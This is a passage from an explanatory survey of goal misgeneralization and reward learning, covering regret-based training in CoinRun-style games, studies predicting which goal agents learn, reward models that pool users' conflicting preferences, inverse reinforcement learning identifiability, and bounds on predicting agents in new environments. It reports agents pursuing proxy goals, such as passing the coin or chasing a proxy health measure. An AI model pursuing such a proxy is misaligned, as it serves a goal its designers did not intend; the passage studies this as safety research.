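Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the first game, every version worked at a 1% share, and some worked below that. The simplest version stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels, so a single distinguishing level can produce many similar ones. Given the exact best possible reward, ACCEL worked well in all three games at every share above zero. In the dish game, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did less to prevent failure at the lowest shares than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

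When no training level distinguished the intended goal from the proxy and ACCEL's changes couldn't create one that did, agents trained with regret-based methods learned the proxy too. ACCEL succeeded from the same starting point once it could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Regret-based training can therefore find informative levels only among those the designers have made possible, so it doesn't get around the identification problem.

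The other failure came from estimating regret. A program that solved each maze made it possible to calculate the best possible reward exactly, but designers of more realistic tasks won't have such a program. The alternative was to use the highest reward the agent had ever got on that level. In distinguishing levels of the keys and chests game, chests are scarce and an agent rarely does well by luck, so its highest reward is often below the best possible one, and regret is underestimated. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

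Sometimes designers have no reward information from the new environment. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with the coin moved and no reward given. Their algorithm produced two hypotheses about the original reward, reaching the end of the level or getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. One human choice can therefore settle which goal was intended, which more of the original levels could not do, provided that the right goal is among the options. The algorithm is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, and CoinRun is an easy case because there was one obvious alternative to the coin.

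### Which of the permitted goals an agent learns

Lack of identification means that the data permit the wrong goal, but transport theory doesn't predict whether the agent will learn it. The theory can show that source data are consistent with any risk between 0% and 15%, and a statistician can report that range or decline to give a number. An agent in a new level has to act, unless its designers have given it a way to stop and ask for help. What it does depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of its neural network, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others. A fitted risk score extrapolates in the same way to people unlike any in the source data, and transport theory doesn't predict what it will return for them either.

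Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. The behavior of the agent in their keys and chests game fits this expectation. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so the main difficulty was finding keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

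How the input is encoded can also affect which goal an agent learns. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish game, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one thing. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one dish grid, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. The extra grids gave no new information about the maze or the reward, so they can't have changed what the training data could identify.

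It is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. A later study with a similar kind of network found that shape usually mattered more.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history. They trained 298 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, with three million steps for each object. For some agents, the training maze also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects,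 placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. One color and two shapes among these objects had never been part of a training goal.

The choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never rewarded a particular choice between most of these objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit one score per object for each agent. These scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Crosses had the strongest influence on later choices and the color black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

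Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still tended to go for blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it barely learned to prefer the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone.

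Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model called latent policy gradients. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and an agent is more likely to reach objects with higher values. Training on a goal object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, the values start at zero, the fixed level is 1, and the features share each increase equally.

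| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After an agent trains on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 is left to add, so the cross shape gets half the value it would have got from scratch. The last two agents trained on the same two goals, but in a different order. Both can reach either goal, but they differ on a blue cross.

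The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted model, shape accounts for about two thirds of the value of a red cross in a new agent and nearly 90% of the value of a black one. The model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Fitted to all the data, it identified the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference, compared with 77% for a version that considered only the last training stage. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures are 79% and 72%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order matters much less overall than it does in the table.

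Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. They tested the model on new training histories but not on new objects. To predict what an agent would do with a green circle, the model needed records of what similar agents had done with green objects and circles. To use this method for a more complicated system, a designer would first have to train many versions of that system and watch them in the new environment.

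## Reward models applied to people whose preferences differ

The game-playing agents learned the wrong goal even though their training reward was correct, but chatbot developers have no correct reward to start from, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during further training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. A long or blunt answer may please one user and annoy another, so a single score for it has the same weakness as a single credit score for tenants with and without vouchers.

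### How choices become a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers to it, and r is the reward, then

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y′) − r(x,y))).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1.1 higher wins 75% of the time, and one whose reward is 2.2 higher wins 90%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P(winner preferred to loser). Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted choice.

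Suppose group A prefers a detailed answer to a short one 80% of the time and group B does so 30% of the time. If group A made 90% of the choices in the training data, the pooled rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

| | Detailed answer preferred | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 80% | 1.39 |
| Group B alone | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled data | 75% | 1.10 |

The pooled model favors the detailed answer, so it is right 75% of the time overall but only 30% of the time for group B. As with voucher holders, changing the mix of training data doesn't solve this unless the data also include who is choosing. With equal numbers from each group, people would still choose the detailed answer 55% of the time, so the model would still favor it. If more than 60% of the choices came from group B, the model would usually be wrong for group A instead.

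When groups of similar size want opposite things, pooling their data can erase the preference. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. The same thing can happen when the missing variable is a circumstance rather than a type of person. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (jsteinhardt, 2018) describes a hypothetical model of drink purchases that doesn't record the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, so the model may treat the choices as partly random and move the drinks' estimated values closer together, or it may attribute the choices to another variable that correlates with temperature.

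With more than two answers, pooling users' preferences can produce a ranking that contradicts the majority's. Suppose 60% of users rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a humorous one third, while the other 40% rank them detailed, humorous, short. Most users prefer the short answer to either of the others, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The detailed answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the humorous one, an average of 70%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison therefore ranks the detailed answer first. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) that averaging over unrecorded differences between users amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate.

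### Differences in real choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that people favor or reject in seven datasets of human choices between answers. They trained a small network to describe each pair of answers by a few of 32 learned features, then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so they train a single reward model on contradictory choices.

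These collections differ in their prompts as well as their people, so they can't show that individuals disagree. Better evidence comes from Community Alignment, a data set from Meta that records who made each choice. Overall, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. This was by far the most divisive feature they found. Adjusting only this preference for each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of that person's other choices by about 1%.

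People seem to differ more in how strongly they prefer longer answers than in whether they prefer them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures preferences on a scale where 0 means none, and puts the preference for wordier answers at 0.34 in one data set, 0.26 in another and 0.16 in general LMArena data. The preference for politeness is about 0.15 in the first two and almost zero in the third. These are averages, so a minority could still prefer short or blunt answers.

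### When users write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment and the user's choice as the outcome. They want to know how people would choose if somebody showed them a given prompt and pair of answers, including people who would never have written that prompt. Three assumptions are enough to learn this from recorded choices:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make whenever they saw that prompt and those answers.
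- Unconfoundedness: what people would choose is unrelated to which prompts and answers they saw.
- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

No data set could include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken the third assumption. They assume a limited number of features, such as topic, length and accuracy, determine the reward, and require only that every combination of features can appear. A model can then score a new answer using the choices people made about other answers with the same features.

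Unconfoundedness fails when users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In the paper's example, medical experts ask more specialized questions than other people do, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Suppose experts prefer the answer with jargon 80% of the time and patients 30% of the time, whatever the question. If experts ask 90% of the technical questions and 10% of the everyday ones, users prefer the answer with jargon 75% of the time on technical questions and 35% on everyday ones. A reward model would learn that jargon suits technical questions, although neither group's preference depends on the topic. A newly diagnosed patient who asked a technical question would then get an answer that patients usually reject.

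Assigning the prompts at random would remove this false effect of topic. An equal mix of experts and patients would choose the jargon 55% of the time on both kinds of question. The two groups would still disagree, so the developer would still have to record expertise. The data would also have to include patients' choices on technical questions, as the overlap condition requires.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to test how much overlap matters. Some of its annotators had asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, while others had tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the less harmful one. An extended version of the data adds synthetic labels for the choice each annotator would have made under the other standard. The researchers trained each reward model on 30,000 examples and varied the share in which the standard matched the type of prompt. Every model received the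 standard as an input. The table gives accuracy on mismatched test examples, such as a prompt meant to provoke harm whose answers are judged on helpfulness. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Matching examples in training | Ordinary model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
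| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The second model computes one summary of the text and passes it to a separate output for each standard. The third adds an adversary, a network trained to predict the standard from the summary. Training makes the summary less useful to the adversary, which discourages the model from relying on the type of prompt. The adversary helped when the data included some mismatched examples. Without any, both designs did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so neither made up for the missing data.

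On matching test examples, by contrast, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as the share of matching examples in training went from 50% to 100%. A developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would therefore see the model improve while it got worse at judging the missing combinations. The experiment is easier than real life in one respect, since developers rarely know which standard a user has in mind. Some of its labels are also synthetic.

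### Answers that are too alike

Overlap can also fail because of the answers themselves. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a data set of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs.

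As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test pairs barely changed, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full data set, it was 59.7%. The training data included conflicting pairs, so unlimited data would have identified the reward, but there were too few of these pairs. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, but only about 14% do at 0.9.

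For some values, the comparisons needed to learn people's preferences may hardly exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, such as a religious and a secular response to grief. Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

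Developers usually collect people's choices among several answers drawn at random from one or more models. On average, sets of four such answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. A religious user choosing among four secular answers can't reveal a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60%.

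They then tried to train models toward each of four values, using an AI judge to choose the preferred answers. Models fine-tuned on randomly drawn answers beat the original model about half the time, which is no improvement, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers won around 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labeled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but it doesn't show that real users would be happier.

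Zhang and colleagues collected the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment by having people choose among varied answers. For 2,582 of the prompts, they had at least ten people judge the answers, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would also generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, balanced across types of user. They recommend asking people for their reasons too, which Zhang and colleagues did for 44% of comparisons.

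### Accuracy across users, groups and languages

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. They took 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted in the answer, and had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer to each that covered the list and one that avoided it. The most accurate model tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that covered the list 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area.

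In the main test, the models were given the user's question but no other information about the user. They could beat chance only because users often want what most people want, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and perhaps because human raters found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general. Reward models fine-tuned for personalization did worse, at 49% to 68%, but they had only one question per user to learn from. The benchmark also never gives the same pair of answers to two users with opposite preferences, so it can't test whether a model would tell groups A and B apart.

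Reward models match the opinions of some demographic groups better than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the South and people with less education. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not correct the differences. Because the study used survey answers rather than chatbot replies, it doesn't show how often a reward model would pick the wrong reply for a poorly matched group.

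Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, measured agreement with human choices more directly. They found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language than on matching texts in mainstream white English. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between groups' average rewards in all eight leading models it tested, with smaller differences in the two best. Average rewards are harder to interpret than accuracy because human choices don't determine a reward's level for a given prompt. If the groups' prompts differ, part of the gap may be arbitrary.

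The accuracy gap between English and other languages has narrowed on at least one test. *M-RewardBench* (2024) translated an English benchmark into 23 languages and found significantly lower accuracy outside English. Two newer models in *CroCo* (2026) outperform the models from that study. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that the gap depends on the task and the model family. The GPT models it tested did slightly better outside English on two of three kinds of task.

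A translated benchmark marks the same answer as correct in every language, so it tests whether a model can read Hindi but not whether people in India prefer a different answer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) makes this criticism and offers a benchmark built around cultural knowledge instead.

Reward models trained on the same choices can still end up with different values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language model, and found systematic differences that persisted when the source and amount of preference data were the same. This would be expected if the choices leave some values undetermined and the language model each was built on supplies them.

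### What behavior leaves undetermined

Developers can also infer a reward from people's behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual model has states, actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many rewards can explain the same behavior, but not all of the differences between them matter.

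One harmless difference is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. A robot that walks from the hall to the kitchen gains 9 extra points. If it then walks back, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the round trip adds nothing to its total. Over any endless route, the discounted extra points add up to −Φ of the starting state. The robot can't change where it started, so the best behavior is the same under both rewards, whatever the dynamics, and developers don't need data to choose between them.

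Other differences don't show up in training but matter later. Suppose an assistant can respond to a vague request by guessing what the user meant and answering directly, or by asking a question first. Asking has a reward of 3. Two rewards for answering directly might be as follows.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The guess is right | 5 | 10 |
| The guess is wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Average for familiar users (half the guesses right) | 5 | 5 |
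| Average for new users (a tenth of the guesses right) | 5 | 1 |

With familiar users, both rewards favor answering directly, and no amount of expert behavior in that setting can distinguish them. With new users, the second reward favors asking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such disagreements can be arbitrarily large. A third reward, 36.25 for a right guess and −26.25 for a wrong one, also averages 5 with familiar users but −20 with new ones, and other numbers could produce any average with new users while keeping the average of 5 with familiar ones. The same is true of every action whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment. The result requires that rewards can depend on an action's consequences, as they do in this example.

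Asking people to compare outcomes would distinguish the two rewards in this example. Under the first reward, they would be indifferent between a right and a wrong guess, and under the second they would nearly always choose the right one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behavior identify the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, if people choose according to a formula like Bradley–Terry. Comparisons between complete episodes leave more of the reward undetermined, including its value in any situation that never arises in training. If the new environment makes such a situation possible, the developer needs comparisons that include it, perhaps from a simulation.

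The proof depends on people making mistakes. If everyone always chose the better option, the data would show only that a right guess is better than asking and asking is better than a wrong guess. That isn't enough to decide whether to guess or ask when a guess has a 50% chance of being right. How often people choose the worse option shows how much better the other one is.

This reasoning fails when people disagree. The pooled 75% in the first example could come from a population in which everyone picks the detailed answer three times out of four, or from a mix of groups A and B. If each person chooses only once, the two populations produce identical data. If each person made 20 similar choices, members of group A would pick the detailed answer about 16 times and members of group B about 6 times, so the groups would be easy to tell apart. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community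 Alignment and 19 in PRISM, an earlier data set designed to capture disagreement.

### Watching the same person in a second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much one environment leaves open. They assume an agent that usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and an observer who knows the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. For any numbers v(s) that the observer cares to pick, the reward

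f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σs′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

explains the behavior perfectly. Here T gives the dynamics and λ measures how random the agent is. With ten states and four actions there are 40 unknown rewards but only 30 independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Ten numbers therefore remain free, one for each state.

The free numbers represent how much the agent values being in each state, including what it expects to gain from there. Observing behavior in one environment isn't enough to separate this value from the immediate reward. Someone who takes a badly paid training course may enjoy it or may want the job it leads to. If they still take the course when it no longer leads to the job, they probably enjoy it. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals in the same way.

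Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics, or under a second discount factor, can identify the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behavior. So a developer could learn more by watching people in two settings where the same actions have different consequences than by collecting any amount of further data in one. If the settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated behavior become large errors in the estimated reward.

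The theorem requires the reward for each action in each state to be the same in both environments. In the assistant example, the average reward for answering directly changes with the users, so the analyst would have to treat a right guess and a wrong guess as separate states. Comparing two groups of users is also risky, because their preferences may differ along with their circumstances. In a selection diagram, S would then point at the reward as well as the dynamics. Watching the same people in both settings is safer, as long as their preferences don't change. The data can also reveal some violations, since with more than two actions there are usually more equations than unknowns. If no single reward fits the behavior in both settings, either the preferences differ or the model of how people choose is wrong.

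## Predicting an agent in a new environment from its past behavior

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on what it expects its actions to cause. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map. If the map marks a highway as the destination, the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses causal models to work out how much an agent's behavior in training can reveal about its choices in a new environment.

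### What the observer assumes

Bellot and colleagues describe an agent as if it had an internal structural causal model of its environment. A belief is any probability that follows from this model. They don't claim that anything inside the system looks like a causal model, only that its behavior fits one. Their main results rest on three assumptions:

- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model. Utility runs from 0 to 1.
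- The internal model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. The paper calls this grounding.
- The observer knows how often each recorded outcome, including the utility, follows each action in training.

The third assumption requires the agent to have tried every action at least occasionally. Otherwise, there are no records of what would have happened if it had taken the untried actions. For example, a landlord who never accepts applicants with poor credit has no records of how they would have behaved as tenants.

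### Two models of the same patients

The paper's main example is an imaginary medical agent that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, Z, also affects whether a patient gets well. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody records a patient's type. In training, types 1 and 4 have Z = 1 (blood pressure under control), and the others have Z = 0. Somebody now wants to use the agent for patients who all take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, in training and according to two possible internal models of the new patients.

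| Patient type | Z in training | What works in training | What works once Z = 1, model A | What works once Z = 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, where treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two. Their predictions differ for the new patients. In model A, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. In model B, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An agent with model A would therefore choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0. No amount of training data could show which model an agent has.

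If model A is true but the agent has learned model B, it will pick a treatment that works for 20% of patients over one that works for 80%. This agent has the right goal, unlike the one that ran past the coin, and its beliefs about training are also correct.

### The worst-case preference gap

An agent's preference gap between two actions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, under the agent's internal model. Bellot and colleagues calculate the lowest value this gap could have in any model that fits the training data.

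In the medical example, the second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients and already had Z = 1. The data show that treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half. The other 60% never had Z = 1 in training, so the data are consistent with either treatment working for all of them or for none.

| | Lowest possible success rate once Z = 1 | Highest possible success rate once Z = 1 |
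|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

In the worst case for treatment 1, its success rate is 0.4 and treatment 0's is 0.8, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its success rate is 0.2 and treatment 1's is 1.0, a gap of −0.8. An observer can rule out one treatment only if the other has a higher success rate even in its own worst case. Both gaps are negative, so the agent might choose either treatment. Model B has a gap of exactly −0.4, so no calculation could raise that lower limit without more information.

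### When an observer can rule out an action

Suppose the new environment sets Z to some value z, and the agent sees nothing else about the patient. An observer can rule out action d* if, for some other action d,

P_d(z, Y=1) > P_d*(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here Y = 1 means that the patient gets well, and the subscript is the action the agent takes in training. The left side is the lowest success rate that any model allows for d, and the right side is the highest for d*. The agent may also see features c. Among the training cases in which it took action d, let q_d be the share with both c and z, u_d the average utility in those cases, and m_d the share without z. The condition becomes

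u_d q_d / (q_d + m_d) > (u_d* q_d* + m_d*) / (q_d* + m_d*).

The denominators allow for people whose features might change to c once Z is set. Bellot and colleagues prove that if no action d satisfies the condition, some internal model both fits the training data and makes d* the best choice.

The most important quantity is often P(z), the share of training cases that already looked like the new environment. If 80% of patients had Z = 1 in training, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 60%. The observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the observer can be sure of this only if the share is above two thirds. In the original CoinRun experiment, P(z) was zero because the coin was never in the middle of a training level. The gap could therefore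 be anything from −1 to 1, even for an agent whose goal is certainly to get the coin.

Adding training environments can tighten the bounds but never loosen them, because each environment gives its own bounds and the observer can use the tightest. Suppose the new environment sets both blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of patients in ordinary training had both the right blood pressure and the right diet. If treatment 1 succeeds for 100% of those patients and the alternative for 50%, the worst-case gap for treatment 1 is 0.3 − 0.85 = −0.55. If the agent also trained in a clinic that put everyone on the diet, and 80% of patients there had the right blood pressure, the same success rates give a gap of at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This requires the agent to have learned to predict the effects of its actions in both environments.

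Causal assumptions can help even more. If blood pressure and recovery have no unmeasured common cause, the success rates among training patients with Z = 1 also hold when a drug sets Z to 1. Treatment 1 then works for 100% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 50%, although only 40% of patients had Z = 1 in training. But this helps predict the agent only if its internal model also includes the assumption, which it may not, even if the assumption is true of real patients.

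### When nobody says what has changed

An agent may learn that a mechanism has changed without learning how. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then can't rule out any action by the agent, whatever the training data. In the medical example, the new mechanism might reverse every patient's value of Z from training, so that types 1 and 4 would have Z = 0 and the others Z = 1. No training record shows how any type responds to its new value.

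Data on the new population's features can narrow the range, even without data on outcomes. Suppose the agent moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1 (high blood pressure, in this version), compared with 40% in training. Only 10% of the new patients have Z = 0, so at least three quarters of the 40% who would have had Z = 1 in training still have it. Treatment 1 therefore works for at least 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of the new patients with Z = 1, and treatment 0 works for at most 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of them. The worst-case gap for treatment 1 is about −0.56, compared with −1 when the agent knows nothing about the change. If all the new patients had Z = 1, it would be −0.4 again.

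For treatment 0, the paper's formula gives a limit of −1, which provides no information. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't always give the best possible limit. Here it allows treatment 1 a success rate of 111%, and capping that rate at 100% improves the limit to −0.89.

### Agents with errors or the wrong goal

The same reasoning works for an agent whose beliefs about training are slightly wrong, but the bounds get wider. Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. They used random sampling to estimate the worst-case gaps as −0.55 and −0.88. The exact limits at this tolerance are −0.6 and −0.9, so the sampling missed the most extreme models. An agent may also ignore small differences between actions. If it ignores differences below 0.25,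 an observer who knows that the gap is at least 0.2 still can't predict its choice.

The bounds widen further if the agent pursues a proxy, such as making its own measure of health, Y*, equal 1. Suppose that among patients with Z = 1 who get well, Y* = 1 for at least a proportion α, whichever treatment they had. When α = 0.9, Y* = 1 for at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the new patients if they get treatment 1. It might equal 1 for all of them if they get treatment 0, because Y* can also be 1 for patients who stay ill. The worst-case gap is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and, by the same reasoning, 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0.

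Even with α = 1, the gap for treatment 1 would be −0.6 instead of −0.4. To recover the original bound, the observer would also have to assume that the agent never counts an ill patient as a success.

Nobody observes Y*, so α is an assumption about the agent's goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) object in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that an agent may pursue a goal that matches the intended one in training but is uncorrelated with it elsewhere. The bound partly allows for this, since it requires no assumption about the proxy for patients who had Z = 0 in training. But if Z = 1 never occurred in training, α has no effect and the range is again −1 to 1.

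### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behavior can show that an agent regards its decisions as fair. They adapt a standard definition, under which a decision is fair to a person if the expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. If E stands for expected utility in the agent's internal model, the perceived fairness gap for people in group z₀ with features c is

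Υ = E[Y had they been in group z₁ | z₀, c] − E[Y | z₀, c].

The training data determine the second term but don't limit the first, because nobody in the data belongs to both groups. If 70% of these people get well, the agent may believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have got well in the other group. Υ can therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always one unit wide and always includes zero, so we can't infer from an agent's behavior that it regards a decision as unfair, or that it regards the decision as even approximately fair.

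The theorem covers only the agent's beliefs, so an auditor can still count how often an agent rejects people from each group, as the plaintiffs in *Louis* wanted to do with SafeRent's scores. An appendix to the paper considers the direct effect of group membership when an experimenter holds every other feature fixed. An agent's behavior limits what it can believe about this effect, but those limits always include zero too.

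Behavior can reveal more about perceived harm, the agent's belief that a patient would have recovered with the other treatment but doesn't with this one. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the agent may believe that treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients. The paper's general formula gives the right range here but is wrong in other cases. For example, if both treatments cured everyone, it would imply that each harms everyone. The correct lower limit is the alternative's success rate minus the treatment's, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is the smaller of the alternative's success rate and the treatment's failure rate.

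### What skilled behavior reveals

An observer can learn much more by assuming that an agent performs well in many environments. Levine explains the method with two treatments and a hidden variable. Treatment A can work only when the variable is 1, and treatment B only when it is 0. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and raises α until the agent switches from B to A. If the agent switches at α = 0.4, it must expect both treatments to succeed equally often at that point, so 0.4a = 0.6b, where a and b are the success rates of A and B when they can work. The agent therefore believes that a is 1.5 times b.

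A 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt extends this to every part of the environment that affects utility. If we know an agent's utility and the agent responds optimally to every change in a large family of changes, its choices almost always determine the full causal model of those parts. If its responses are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision doesn't alter the variables that affect its utility. It also assumes unlimited, exact observations of the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Levine lists a version for finite samples as an open problem.

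This doesn't conflict with the bounds for the medical agent, because the theorem assumes good performance in the kind of environment where the medical agent's performance is in doubt.

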